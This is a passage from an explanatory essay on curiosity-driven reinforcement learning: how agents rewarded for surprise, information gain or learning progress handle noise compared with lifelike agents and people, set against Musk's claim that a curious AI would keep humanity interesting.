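When the agents knew the map, they had nothing more to learn once they found the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents then stayed on the dispenser, because its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. The Kullback–Leibler agent started walking at random, because every action now had zero value to it. Aslanides attributes at least part of that agent's lead in this version to the random walk.

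When the agents had to learn about each tile, the Kullback–Leibler agent had a reason to keep exploring and covered almost the whole maze. The Shannon agent did worse than the Square agent, and Aslanides attributes this to planning. Surprise has no upper limit, so the planner had to guess how large the rewards could be, and a bad guess can make the agent pursue ever less likely events. Some of the Shannon agent's poor result may therefore come from the planner rather than noise.

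The random walk counts against Musk's argument. A Kullback–Leibler agent that had learned all it could about people and everything else would be indifferent between helping people and harming them.

### What the theorems guarantee

The mathematical results apply to far more than small mazes. Aslanides reports, crediting Orseau, that the Square and Shannon agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments, meaning that, with probability 1, the reward the agent can expect from its own behaviour approaches the most that any behaviour could earn in the true environment. He reports asymptotic optimality for the Kullback–Leibler agent in general environments, including noisy ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, claim optimality for both kinds of agent only in deterministic environments that a computer could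 simulate.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the Kullback–Leibler agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. They also showed that it avoids actions leading to traps it could never escape. An agent that seeks ordinary reward, by contrast, can settle into a routine and never find out what else it could have done. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to balance exploring against collecting rewards, so it can put all its effort into exploring.

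These results hold in the limit of endless experience, and they don't specify how long it takes to get close to that limit. The agent also need not become certain of anything. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can rule it out, and there is always a similar hypothesis about a later date.

### When noise still pays

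The Kullback–Leibler agent stops gaining information from noise only once it knows what kind of noise it is. Suppose a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The expected gain is 0.28 bits from the first toss, about 2.7 bits in total from the first 100, about 6 bits from the first 10,000, and about 9.4 bits from the first million. The gain grows so slowly that the agent would soon find something more informative, even though those million tosses carry some 720,000 bits of surprise on average. The agent would stay longer with more complicated noise. For a generator with 256 symbols whose frequencies could be anything, a million symbols yield roughly 1,500 bits of gain, but more than 7 million bits of surprise.

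Whether something counts as noise or information depends on the agent's hypotheses. Leike notes that the rewards for entropy and for information coincide when all the hypotheses are deterministic. Such an agent has a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of heads and tails, and none in which the coin is fair. Each toss rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent gains a full bit per toss and gets just as stuck as the Shannon agent.

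Because of this, two agents that make exactly the same predictions about the tape that repeats 1,000 random symbols can differ in whether they want to play it. If an agent treats the tape's contents as an unknown fact, playing it once brings 8,000 bits of information gain. An agent gains nothing if its only hypothesis is that the machine generates the symbols at random the first time and then repeats them.

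People are ambiguous in the same way. One agent might treat a person's next decision as random and lose interest after learning the person's habits. Another might treat the decision as evidence about the person's memories and plans, and so have far more to learn.

The theory also requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, which Aslanides calls the only strong assumption in the setup. Suppose an agent considers only the two biased hypotheses from the earlier example, but the coin is fair. If there have been two more heads than tails, the agent thinks a bias towards heads is 81 times as likely as a bias towards tails. But with a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails will keep becoming equal as the tossing continues. Whenever they are equal, the agent considers both biases equally likely and expects to gain 0.531 bits from the next toss. (The chance that they are equal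 after 100 tosses is about 8%.) The agent's actual gains never add up to more than 1 bit, because later losses cancel earlier gains. But it chooses by expected gain, so a fair coin can keep attracting it. A similar mistake could keep an agent interested in people, since no simple hypothesis fits them either.

Orseau and colleagues make the assumption as safe as they can by including every environment that a computer program could simulate, even those involving chance, and giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. As a result, no computer can run the agent exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that, for an agent with a limited lifetime, a program can get as close as desired to the best behaviour by repeatedly revising its answer. But there is no way to tell when the current answer is close enough to act on.

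### Approximations that can run

Practical systems use neural networks as world models. Nobody can list all the hypotheses that a network with millions of adjustable numbers might represent, so designers have looked for substitutes for information gain.

VIME (variational information maximizing exploration), which Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, follows the theory most closely. Its network stores a range of plausible values for each adjustable number instead of a single value. Each observation shifts and narrows these ranges, and the agent's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new ranges and the old ones. If the network updated its ranges perfectly, the expected reward would equal the expected information gain.

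Wrong assumptions about noise can inflate this reward. Suppose the network is estimating a sensor's average reading and assumes that single readings typically differ from the average by 1 unit, when they actually differ by 10. Each reading then shifts its estimate about ten times as far as it should. The reward grows with the square of the shift, so it is about a hundred times too high. It still shrinks as the readings accumulate, but meanwhile the sensor can give the agent more reward than things from which it would learn much more.

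Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. Each network stands in for one hypothesis. If the networks output probabilities, the designer can use the second formula for information gain, subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction.

For a pixel that is randomly black or white, networks that have each seen their own 100 examples will all predict close to grey (0.5). The variance between their predictions will be about 0.0025, which is 1% of the 0.25 squared error that a prediction-error reward would give. Rewarding disagreement therefore works if the networks treat new noise like the noise they have already seen. But with a full screen of static, networks that have not learned to recognise static in general may each guess differently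 about every new screen, so the reward returns. The agent can also ignore something it could have learned, because networks that all make the same mistake do not disagree.

In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise directly. Their network predicts what comes next and how much of its own error will be due to noise, and the agent's reward is the error minus that estimate. For the random pixel, a good estimate leaves a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while an estimate of 0.20 leaves a reward of 0.05 that never goes away. Estimates that are too high could be worse for people. A network that has barely begun to learn how people behave makes large errors about them, which look much like errors caused by noise. If the network attributes these errors to noise, the agent loses its reward for studying people before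 it has learned much about them.

*Curiosity in Hindsight*, by Jarrett and colleagues, adds a second network that summarises, after each outcome, the part that could not have been predicted. The world model receives this summary as an extra input. With a television that switches to a random channel, the summary would be the channel number. A world model that knows the channels can then reconstruct the picture, so its error is small and the agent receives little reward. The method depends on what the summary contains. If it misses some of the noise, the agent will still be rewarded for that noise. If it includes things that the world model could have learned to predict, the agent has no incentive to learn them.

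### Where this leaves people

With good hypotheses and exact calculations, an agent that seeks information gain would prefer a person it doesn't fully understand to a random generator that it does. This result is far better for Musk's argument than that of the surprise-seeking agent, which might prefer the generator by a factor of a million. But seeking information gain only removes the attraction of known noise. The agent still values a bit of information about a person exactly as much as a bit about anything else, and in the maze it left the noisy tile to look at empty corridors.

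Even the rocks on Mars, which Musk finds boring, would seriously rival humanity as a source of information. A map of the planet's surface with one pixel per square centimetre would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ pixels. If the agent learned only a tenth of a bit from each, it would gain 1.4 × 10¹⁷ bits from the whole map. Eight billion people, each making choices at 10 bits per second, produce that many bits in about three weeks. Humanity would therefore provide more information than Mars within a month if the agent counted all those choices as information, but this could take years if it counted nearly all of them as noise.

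## What does an agent rewarded for learning progress look at?

An agent rewarded for learning progress looks at whatever it is getting better at predicting. It only has to measure how much its predictions improve, whereas an exact calculation of information gain needs a list of hypotheses about the world. The agent gets no reward from noise or from a source it has already mastered, because in both cases its predictions don't improve. People can hold its attention while it is still learning to predict them, as long as nothing else offers faster improvement.

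### Old error minus new error

Learning progress is the old world model's error minus the new model's error on the same data, measured after each round of training. Suppose an agent reads three streams of text and measures its error as average surprise in bits per character. One stream repeats a single letter, which the agent already expects. Another consists of random letters and spaces, and the third is English prose.

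| Rounds of training | Error on repeated letter | Error on random letters | Error on English | Progress on English in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 4.75 | – |
| 1 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

(The figures for English are invented, but they start at the value for a reader who knows nothing and end near the value for one who knows the language well.)

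The agent makes no progress on the repeated letter or the random letters in any round. It therefore prefers English throughout, but by the sixth round reading more earns little reward.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) specifies that the agent must test both versions of its model on the same data. If it instead compared its latest error with the previous one, it could earn a reward by turning from a screen of static to a blank wall. Its error would fall although it had learned nothing, and it could repeat this by turning back to the static and then to the wall.

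### Early systems and robots

Schmidhuber's 1991 system used one network to predict observations and another to predict how much the first would change. The training signals from noise varied wildly but had little lasting effect on the first network. The second network could learn this, so the agent's expected reward from noise was low. In Schmidhuber's two opposite examples of boredom, an agent always stays in the dark or sits in front of a screen of white noise, and in both cases it cannot improve its predictions.

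Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their colleagues brought the idea to robots in the 2000s. These robots choose activities in which their predictions or skills are improving most, which Oudeyer and colleagues call "progress niches". According to *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, such robots learn easy skills first and then move on to harder ones, without anyone setting the order. This happens because errors on an easy skill fall quickly and then level off, and by then the robot can make faster progress on something harder.

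People can also matter to a robot as helpers. *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* points out that most curious robots make no use of the people around them. It describes an exception, a navigating robot that monitors its own successes and failures and expresses "frustration" when stuck, so that a person will help. A curious AI might likewise value people who could help it learn about other things, but only while it learned faster with their help than by itself.

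### Learning Progress Monitoring

Testing two versions of a large model on everything the agent has ever observed is slow, and Schmidhuber listed finding a cheaper measurement among the problems still to be solved. Hou and colleagues propose one called Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM. They first define the noisy-TV problem formally by splitting each observation into two parts:

*o*′ = *g*(*s*′, *a*) + ε

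Here *o*′ is the next observation, *a* is the agent's action, *s*′ is the state the environment ends up in, and *g* is a fixed function. The last term, ε, is noise unrelated to how the environment works. As ε grows, it makes up more of what the agent observes, and an agent rewarded for surprise or novelty increasingly pursues noise.

This definition fits static on a screen better than it fits people. A person's decision may be impossible to predict, but it often changes what happens next, so it is part of how the environment works.

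LPM uses two networks, a world model and an error model:

1. The agent acts, observes the result and calculates the world model's error, which is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted observation and the real one.
2. The error model estimates the error that the previous version of the world model would have made on average in the same situation.
3. The agent's reward is this estimate minus the current error.
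4. At regular intervals, the world model trains on stored observations and the error model trains on the world model's recent errors.

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls. Cutting an error from 0.002 to 0.001 earns as much as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1. So a source can stay rewarding even when the agent already predicts it very well, as long as the error keeps shrinking.

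Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least proportional to it. Because this is only a lower limit, a source with a higher reward doesn't always provide more information. They also explain that the error model estimates an average because a comparison with one particular earlier model could give a negative reward even when the agent had learned something.

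Their simplest test uses images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 is always followed by the same picture, while a picture of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. With LPM, the reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and rewarded the two unequally until then. A method that rewards observations for being unlike earlier ones kept favouring the random digits.

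The researchers then put agents with no other goal in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. LPM agents visited the most places in both versions, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, agents rewarded for dissimilar observations visited the most, 1,276, and judging by its overall average, LPM was about seven places behind.

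In MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, LPM did less well without noise. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and produced a random observation. The table shows results for five of the seven methods, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
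|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on Pathak and colleagues' learned summaries | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but when there was no noise, four of the other six methods explored more than LPM. One likely reason is that a model can learn how a car moves without the car going everywhere it could. LPM's lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version may be chance, because its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

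In Atari games, where agents were also rewarded for scoring points, LPM came first in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders, while the method that had done best there without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's reward faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when it entered an unfamiliar area after about 20 million steps. People might similarly revive a curious AI's interest by doing something new to it and learnable.

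### How the measurement goes wrong

An agent that compares models over too short a period sees almost no progress on anything. If each round of training in the table of text streams consists of 1,000 small updates, the agent's predictions of English improve by only a thousandth of a bit per update, even in the best round. An agent that checked its progress after every update could hardly tell English from random letters.

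Too long a period, by contrast, overstates how fast the agent is still learning. After the sixth round, a comparison with the untrained model shows 3.75 bits of progress on English, although the agent has almost stopped learning. Designers have to choose a period in between. Another method, γ-Progress, does this by comparing the current model with a slowly changing average of its earlier versions.

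Chance can also look like progress. If an agent guesses coin tosses and compares its score on the last ten with its score on the ten before, the two scores will differ on average by about 1.8 correct guesses, or 18 percentage points. With 1,000 guesses in each group, the average difference falls to about 1.8 percentage points. Over time, gains and losses cancel out if the agent counts both. But if it counts only gains, or counts any change as progress, it will keep getting rewards for guessing coin tosses forever.

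In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) give good reasons to count any change as progress. They argue that a rise in errors should also attract an agent, because the task may have changed or the agent may be forgetting how to do it. People seem to react similarly. In an experiment by Collins and Koechlin that the paper cites, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell back to 5%. Chartouny and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed formula for learning progress.

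Forgetting creates another problem, because the agent can be rewarded for learning the same thing twice. Suppose it has reduced its error on English to 1 bit, then studies something else and forgets enough for the error to rise to 3.2 bits. Relearning English earns it another 2.2 bits, and it can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Each cycle would earn nothing if the reward subtracted what the agent lost by forgetting, and 4.4 bits if any change in error counted as progress. A forgetful AI might keep returning to people for this reason, and improving its memory would then make people less interesting to it.

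### Does human curiosity follow learning progress?

Psychologists have tested whether learning progress also drives human curiosity. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces the idea to artificial intelligence and robotics. People seem to track their own progress, but this doesn't reliably keep them away from noise.

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly and had its own fixed probability of revealing a toy. The animation continued until the infant looked away for a second. The researchers used a simple statistical model to calculate how surprising each event should have been, given what the infant had already seen.

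Infants were least likely to look away when an event carried about 1.25 bits of surprise, and more likely to when it was very predictable or very surprising. The effect was small, but larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes.

This preference for medium surprise doesn't show that infants avoid noise, though it is often taken as a sign that they look for what they can learn. An event with 1.25 bits of surprise has a probability of about 42%, and the first experiment had only two possible events, toy or no toy. The infants' favourite level of surprise was therefore close to that of a coin toss, and a learner that preferred this level could watch a fair coin forever.

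*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the role of learning progress directly. In the study, 382 adults played four games in which they guessed which of two foods the members of a family of cartoon monsters liked. In the easiest game, the answer depended on the only feature that varied. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the third, the answer depended on both. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 compulsory rounds of each game, participants played 250 rounds in which they could freely choose the game. About half were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and expected a test, while the others could play whatever they liked.

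The participants told to learn spent 36.9% of their time on the random game, where there was nothing to learn. That was more than they spent on any other game, and far more than the 25% they would have spent by choosing games at random. The others spent 23.4% of their time on the random game and favoured the easiest one. Ten and colleagues say the instructions led some participants to "labor in vain".

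The researchers then tried to predict each person's choices from recent scores, recent changes in score, or both. Using both gave the best predictions for more than 70% of the participants in each group. People who mainly followed progress favoured the random game less than people who mainly sought out games in which they scored badly. Of those who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who sought low scores.

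Since nobody assigned people to these strategies, the comparison can't prove that following progress caused the better results. The measure of progress was also noisy. It was the absolute difference between the scores in the earlier and later parts of the last 15 rounds of a game, so a person guessing at random would average about 14 percentage points of "progress".

Two experiments by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, which involved learnable patterns with some noise, also found an effect of learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* found that people were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. The children tended to choose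 characters that were newer to them or offered more progress.

The clearest evidence that people can get stuck on noise comes from *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs under each. They had to reach a goal image five times, and they knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. From one image on the way, a disc led into a set of 50 images. Under each of these, one disc always led back out, while the other two led to another of the 50 at random. The researchers made sure that each participant found the same goal every time, but varied its value between participants.

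The 57 participants included in the analysis kept returning to the random images. Those whose goal was worth 2 francs had a reason to search for a better one, but they searched just as long in the last round as in the second. Some participants who had found the 4-franc goal went back too, although they had nothing more to gain. Poor knowledge of the route doesn't seem to explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later reconstruct the whole path to the goal.

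A computer model rewarded for visiting rarely seen images matched people's choices better than models rewarded for surprise or information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect measures of learning progress to behave like information gain, but did not test one separately. They compare viewing the random images to changing television channels or scrolling through social media, because each click brought a picture with some content. People might not watch plain static for nearly as long.

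### Why a stronger learner gets bored sooner

The same source can be fascinating to one agent and dull to another, because learning progress also depends on the learner. In Schmidhuber's example, a song that someone has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds arbitrary. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than those who haven't, presumably because they can hear more of its structure.

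Attention can also shift as people gain experience. In *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, Forest, Siegelman and Finn (2022) showed students four streams of shapes at once, whose order ranged from fully predictable within pairs to random. In experiments with 75 and 45 students, attention gradually moved towards the more complex streams, and students who did better on a separate test of pattern learning attended to complex streams earlier. But the most complex stream was random, so some of this shift was towards noise. The students also did no better than chance when tested on the patterns in the streams, so the experiments don't show that students moved on because they had mastered the simpler patterns.

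An artificial agent that learns faster runs out of learning progress sooner. If one agent needs six weeks to complete the six rounds of training on English, an agent that learns a thousand times faster needs about an hour. Both make 3.75 bits of progress per character in total, but the faster agent stops earning reward after that hour. A very capable AI could likewise quickly learn all it can from a fixed record of human behaviour, even one that would occupy human scholars for centuries.

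Greater ability can also make a source more interesting at first. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, because counting how often digits follow one another doesn't help it predict the next one. Schmidhuber points out that a short program can calculate them, so an agent able to find that program would make a lot of progress where a weaker agent saw only noise. An advanced AI might likewise find patterns in human lives that people have never noticed. It would then have more to learn from people than a weaker AI would, but would probably also learn it faster.

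Musk's hope that humanity will stay interesting because it keeps changing fits this kind of agent fairly well. Once the agent had learned the existing patterns, though, human changes would keep its interest only if they created new patterns it could learn, such as a new language or a new kind of art. An endless supply of unpredictable personal choices would not be enough.

The agent might lose interest in people long before it fully understood them. Schmidhuber expects a curious agent to get bored with a source when learning about it takes more effort than learning about something else. In the table, progress on English drops to 0.30 bits in the fifth round, though the agent still has more to learn. If another subject offered 0.50 bits for the same effort, the agent would switch to it.

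## Do curious agents watch lifelike agents or noise when both are present?

Which one a curious agent watches depends on its reward. In one experiment, an agent could look either at figures that moved somewhat like living things or at random motion. Agents rewarded for learning progress favoured the lifelike figures, and agents rewarded for prediction error favoured the noise. A later experiment had no noise source but gave the agent a simulated caregiver who would play with it. The ranking of the rewards was nearly reversed, and the reward that had best kept agents from watching noise led to the least play.

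### A room of moving spheres

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) starts with the example of a baby on a playground bench. A motionless ball soon bores the baby, and so does a merry-go-round, because its motion repeats. Rustling leaves are entertaining for a while but never become predictable. The parent's face is the most interesting thing in view, because the baby can learn to anticipate its expressions and provoke them.

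The experiment was a much simpler version of this scene. The curious agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and could only turn on the spot or stay still. In each quarter of the room, one or two spheres performed one kind of behaviour, and the agent could see at most one quarter's behaviour at a time. The spheres had no faces or other features, so the agent had to tell them apart by their movement.

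Three behaviours imitated lifeless things. A static sphere never moved, a periodic sphere went back and forth between two points, and a noise sphere took steps of a fixed length in random directions. Another four were meant to be lifelike:

- *Reaching:* a sphere visits the objects in its quarter one after another.
- *Chasing:* one sphere pursues another, which runs away and escapes when cornered.
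- *Peekaboo:* a sphere hides behind an object when the agent looks at it, peeks out if the agent keeps looking, and comes back out when the agent looks away.
- *Mimicry:* one sphere moves at random, and a second copies its path after a delay.

Each of the four lifelike behaviours had a predictable version and a partly random one. The partly random versions are closer to how people behave. In reaching, for example, the sphere chose its next object at random from three. That choice was unpredictable, with about 1.6 bits of surprise, but the sphere's path was easy to predict once it set off.

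Kim and colleagues tested each of the eight behaviours in two rooms. The mixed room also contained a static sphere, a periodic sphere and a noise sphere, and the noisy room contained three noise spheres.

### How γ-Progress works

Kim and colleagues introduced γ-Progress, in which the old world model is a slowly changing average of all the earlier versions. After every training update, the program adjusts the old model as follows:

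old model ← γ × old model + (1 − γ) × current model

In the experiments γ was 0.9995, so each update moved the old model 0.05% of the way towards the current one. The program averages the networks' weights, so it has to store only one extra model. As usual with learning progress, the agent's reward is the old model's error minus the current model's.

With this value of γ, the old model lags about 2,000 updates behind the current one, or about 8,000 of the agent's steps. Once the agent has finished learning about something, the old model gradually catches up and the reward disappears.

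An earlier method, δ-Progress, compares the current model with the one from a fixed number of updates ago, δ. The program has to store every version in between. Kim and colleagues found it impractical to store more than three versions of their networks, and used a δ of 1. If the agent's error is falling steadily, γ-Progress therefore measures roughly 2,000 times as much improvement as δ-Progress.

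### Which agents watched the noise

The comparison also included an observer that turned at random and agents rewarded for prediction error, for novelty as measured by RND, or for disagreement between three world models. Kim and colleagues measured the ratio of the time each agent had a lifelike sphere in view to the time it had other spheres in view. They called an agent fixated on noise if its ratio in the noisy room was more than two standard deviations below the random observer's, and indifferent if its ratio in the mixed room was within two standard deviations of the random observer's.

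The table also shows how well each agent's final world model performed compared with the random observer's. A score of 2 means roughly half the random observer's error. In the noisy room, the score counts only predictions about the lifelike spheres.

| Reward | Fixated on noise (of 8 behaviours) | Indifferent (of 8 behaviours) | Performance in mixed room | Performance in noisy room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
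| γ-Progress | 0 | 0 | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| δ-Progress | 0 | 7 | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| RND | 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement | 7 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 8 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| None (random turning) | 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error got stuck on noise every time. It looked at the lifelike spheres so little that it predicted them worse than an observer that turned at random. Disagreement did almost as badly, because its three models' predictions never converged for a sphere moving at random. RND was drawn to the noise spheres in half the cases, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the wide range of positions these spheres visited. δ-Progress avoided noise but usually had no clear preference for anything else, because two models only one update apart were too similar to produce a useful reward.

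In the reference case of a statistical analysis of 371 training runs, the random observer had a lifelike sphere in view about 0.8 times as long as a noise sphere. γ-Progress raised this ratio by about 2.2, to about 3, while prediction error lowered it by about 0.8, almost to zero.

The peekaboo sphere was the only one that reacted to the agent, but in the same analysis it attracted no more attention than a sphere that visited objects. The mimicking pair attracted more than either, although one of its spheres moved entirely at random. The other sphere's movements could be predicted from the first's, so the agent could learn something from the pair. An agent might likewise tolerate a lot of randomness in people if it could still find patterns in how they respond to one another.

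The γ-Progress agents' preference for lifelike spheres did not last. They often watched the spheres in a burst early in training, then lost interest as their predictions became accurate. The spheres followed short scripts, so the agents soon had little left to learn. An agent would take much longer to learn to predict people, but the experiment gives no reason to think its interest would outlast its progress.

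In a pilot study, twelve adults watched ball-shaped robots that stayed still, moved periodically, moved at random or behaved in a lifelike way. Eye tracking showed that they quickly turned their gaze to the lifelike robots, in a pattern similar to the γ-Progress agent's. Kim and colleagues consider the pilot too limited to establish which reward best describes people. In other experiments people were worse at avoiding noise, including the one in which participants kept returning to a set of random images.

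The γ-Progress agent was also given the exact positions of the spheres in view, so it didn't have to find them in an image, and its world model included information about which spheres influenced each other. An earlier design without that information failed to work. The published performance curves cover only the best five of ten training runs. The noise was mild, since a sphere taking small random steps produces far less surprise than a television showing static. Because the agent could only look around, the experiment can't show whether it would have protected the spheres it watched most.

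### A caregiver who plays

Three of the first experiment's five authors also worked on the second, which gave the agent a body and let it take part in what it saw. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a virtual infant in a closed room with a caregiver, a pink ball and a green ball. The infant could walk, turn and move its two arms. Each episode lasted 2,000 steps, and the infant's only reward was one it computed from its own experience.

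A fixed script controlled the caregiver, who did nothing but watch until the infant pointed at something. To point, the infant had to face an object with an arm straight out in front and hold the pose for five steps. What it pointed at determined what happened for the rest of the episode:

- *Hide (pointing at the caregiver):* the caregiver moves to a spot behind the infant, waits for the infant to look, then moves to a new spot behind it.
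- *Roll (pointing at the pink ball):* the caregiver fetches the ball, waits for the infant to look, rolls the ball to it, and later fetches the ball to start again.
- *Chase (pointing at the green ball):* the caregiver repeatedly throws the ball, which bounces off the walls and floor, and retrieves it.

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the infant set off each behaviour, averaged over three training runs of 20 million steps for each reward.

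| Reward | Hide | Roll | Chase | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| δ-Progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| γ-Progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

(The δ-Progress total differs from the sum of its columns because of rounding.)

Doyle and colleagues conclude that curiosity can produce basic social interaction without a reward designed for it. That seems right, but the totals make the caregiver look more interesting than it was. With RND, the infant pointed at a ball in 76% of episodes and at the caregiver in only 15%, half as often as an infant acting at random. Only the disagreement reward made the infant point at the caregiver more often than chance.

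The caregiver was even less useful to the infant rewarded for prediction error, serving only to deliver the pink ball, which a machine could have done equally well. Once the infant had the ball, it spent most of its time knocking it back and forth between its arms. Its world model never learned to predict these collisions well, so the reward kept coming. Doyle and colleagues call this an instance of the white noise problem, another name for the noisy-TV problem. The room contained no source of noise, but the collisions were just as unpredictable to the infant.

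In experiments with the disagreement reward, Doyle and colleagues also varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing, from 1% to 99% of episodes. When the caregiver rarely responded, the infant mainly explored its own body. A responsive caregiver exposed it to harder problems involving the balls and the caregiver's movements, and its world model became better at predicting them. The model became only slightly worse at predicting the balls and caregiver when tested on the experiences of infants whose caregivers rarely responded. Curious agents therefore have a reason to seek out responsive people, who make things happen that the agents would seldom see otherwise.

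### Why the rankings differ

The results for prediction error, disagreement and RND in the two rooms are compatible, because these rewards draw an agent to whatever is still unpredictable or unfamiliar, whether or not it can be learned. That was often the noise in the room with spheres. In the room with the caregiver, it was mostly moving balls and people, and the caregiver was the easiest way to get them moving.

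A much broader comparison also suggests that simple rewards do well when the environment isn't designed to exploit their weaknesses. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same type of agent. The tasks included controlling simulated bodies and playing Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, but none compared people with noise. Plain prediction error was among the best rewards in Craftax when the agent had to play from images without first being trained to score points. No single reward was best in every setting.

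The result for γ-Progress is harder to explain. The infant may have mastered the caregiver's games early and then lost interest, as the observer did with the spheres. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, so a short period of interest would hardly affect the average. But an infant that had mastered the games should have done better when Doyle and colleagues tested each infant's world model on the experiences of the others, where the γ-Progress models made larger errors than those trained with RND or disagreement.

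It's more likely that the infant never really started learning the caregiver's games. The spheres performed most of their routines whatever the observer did, but the caregiver played only when prompted. RND can reward an unfamiliar situation the first time the infant reaches it. A reward for progress comes only after some learning, so the infant may settle on something easier to learn, such as predicting its own movements. Still, the infant that acted at random triggered the caregiver in 39% of episodes, so the γ-Progress infant must have had many chances to discover the games. But it moved around the room far more than the random infant, which may have taken it away from where accidental pointing was most likely.

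Fading rewards may have contributed. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) points out that rewards based on learning progress run out when an agent repeats a behaviour. An infant might therefore stop being rewarded for a game before pointing had become a habit. However, the paper makes the same criticism of RND and disagreement, so fading rewards can't be the whole explanation.

The experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but together they support Musk's argument less than the first does alone. The real world contains plenty of noise, as well as people who do their most interesting things only when someone engages with them. A curious AI would have to ignore the noise and still engage with the people. None of the five rewards did well at both. The obvious next test is to put a television showing static in the room with the caregiver, which nobody seems to have done.

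### Images, real people and partners that learn

Both experiments gave the agent the positions of objects, but a real AI would have to work from something like camera images. An older experiment, in Barkan and Gordon's *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments* (2018), trained an agent on images from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and rewarded it for prediction error. Its world model learned little more than that the next frame would look like the present one, so it made errors, and earned reward, wherever something moved, which in a sitcom is mostly faces and hands. The agent's estimates of where reward would come from even worked fairly well as a face detector, although it had not been taught what a face was.

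The agent had little to look at besides the actors, because Barkan and Gordon had removed captions, subtitles, and scenes with much camera movement, and the videos contained no deliberate source of noise. Since the reward came from change in the image, a television showing static behind the actors would probably have attracted the agent more than their faces.

Tools for such tests are improving. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) adds a caregiver to an existing simulation of an infant's body and generates what the infant would see and feel while being held. The movements come from recordings of an actor holding a doll. The simulated infant is still passive, so the simulator has not yet shown what a curious infant would look at.

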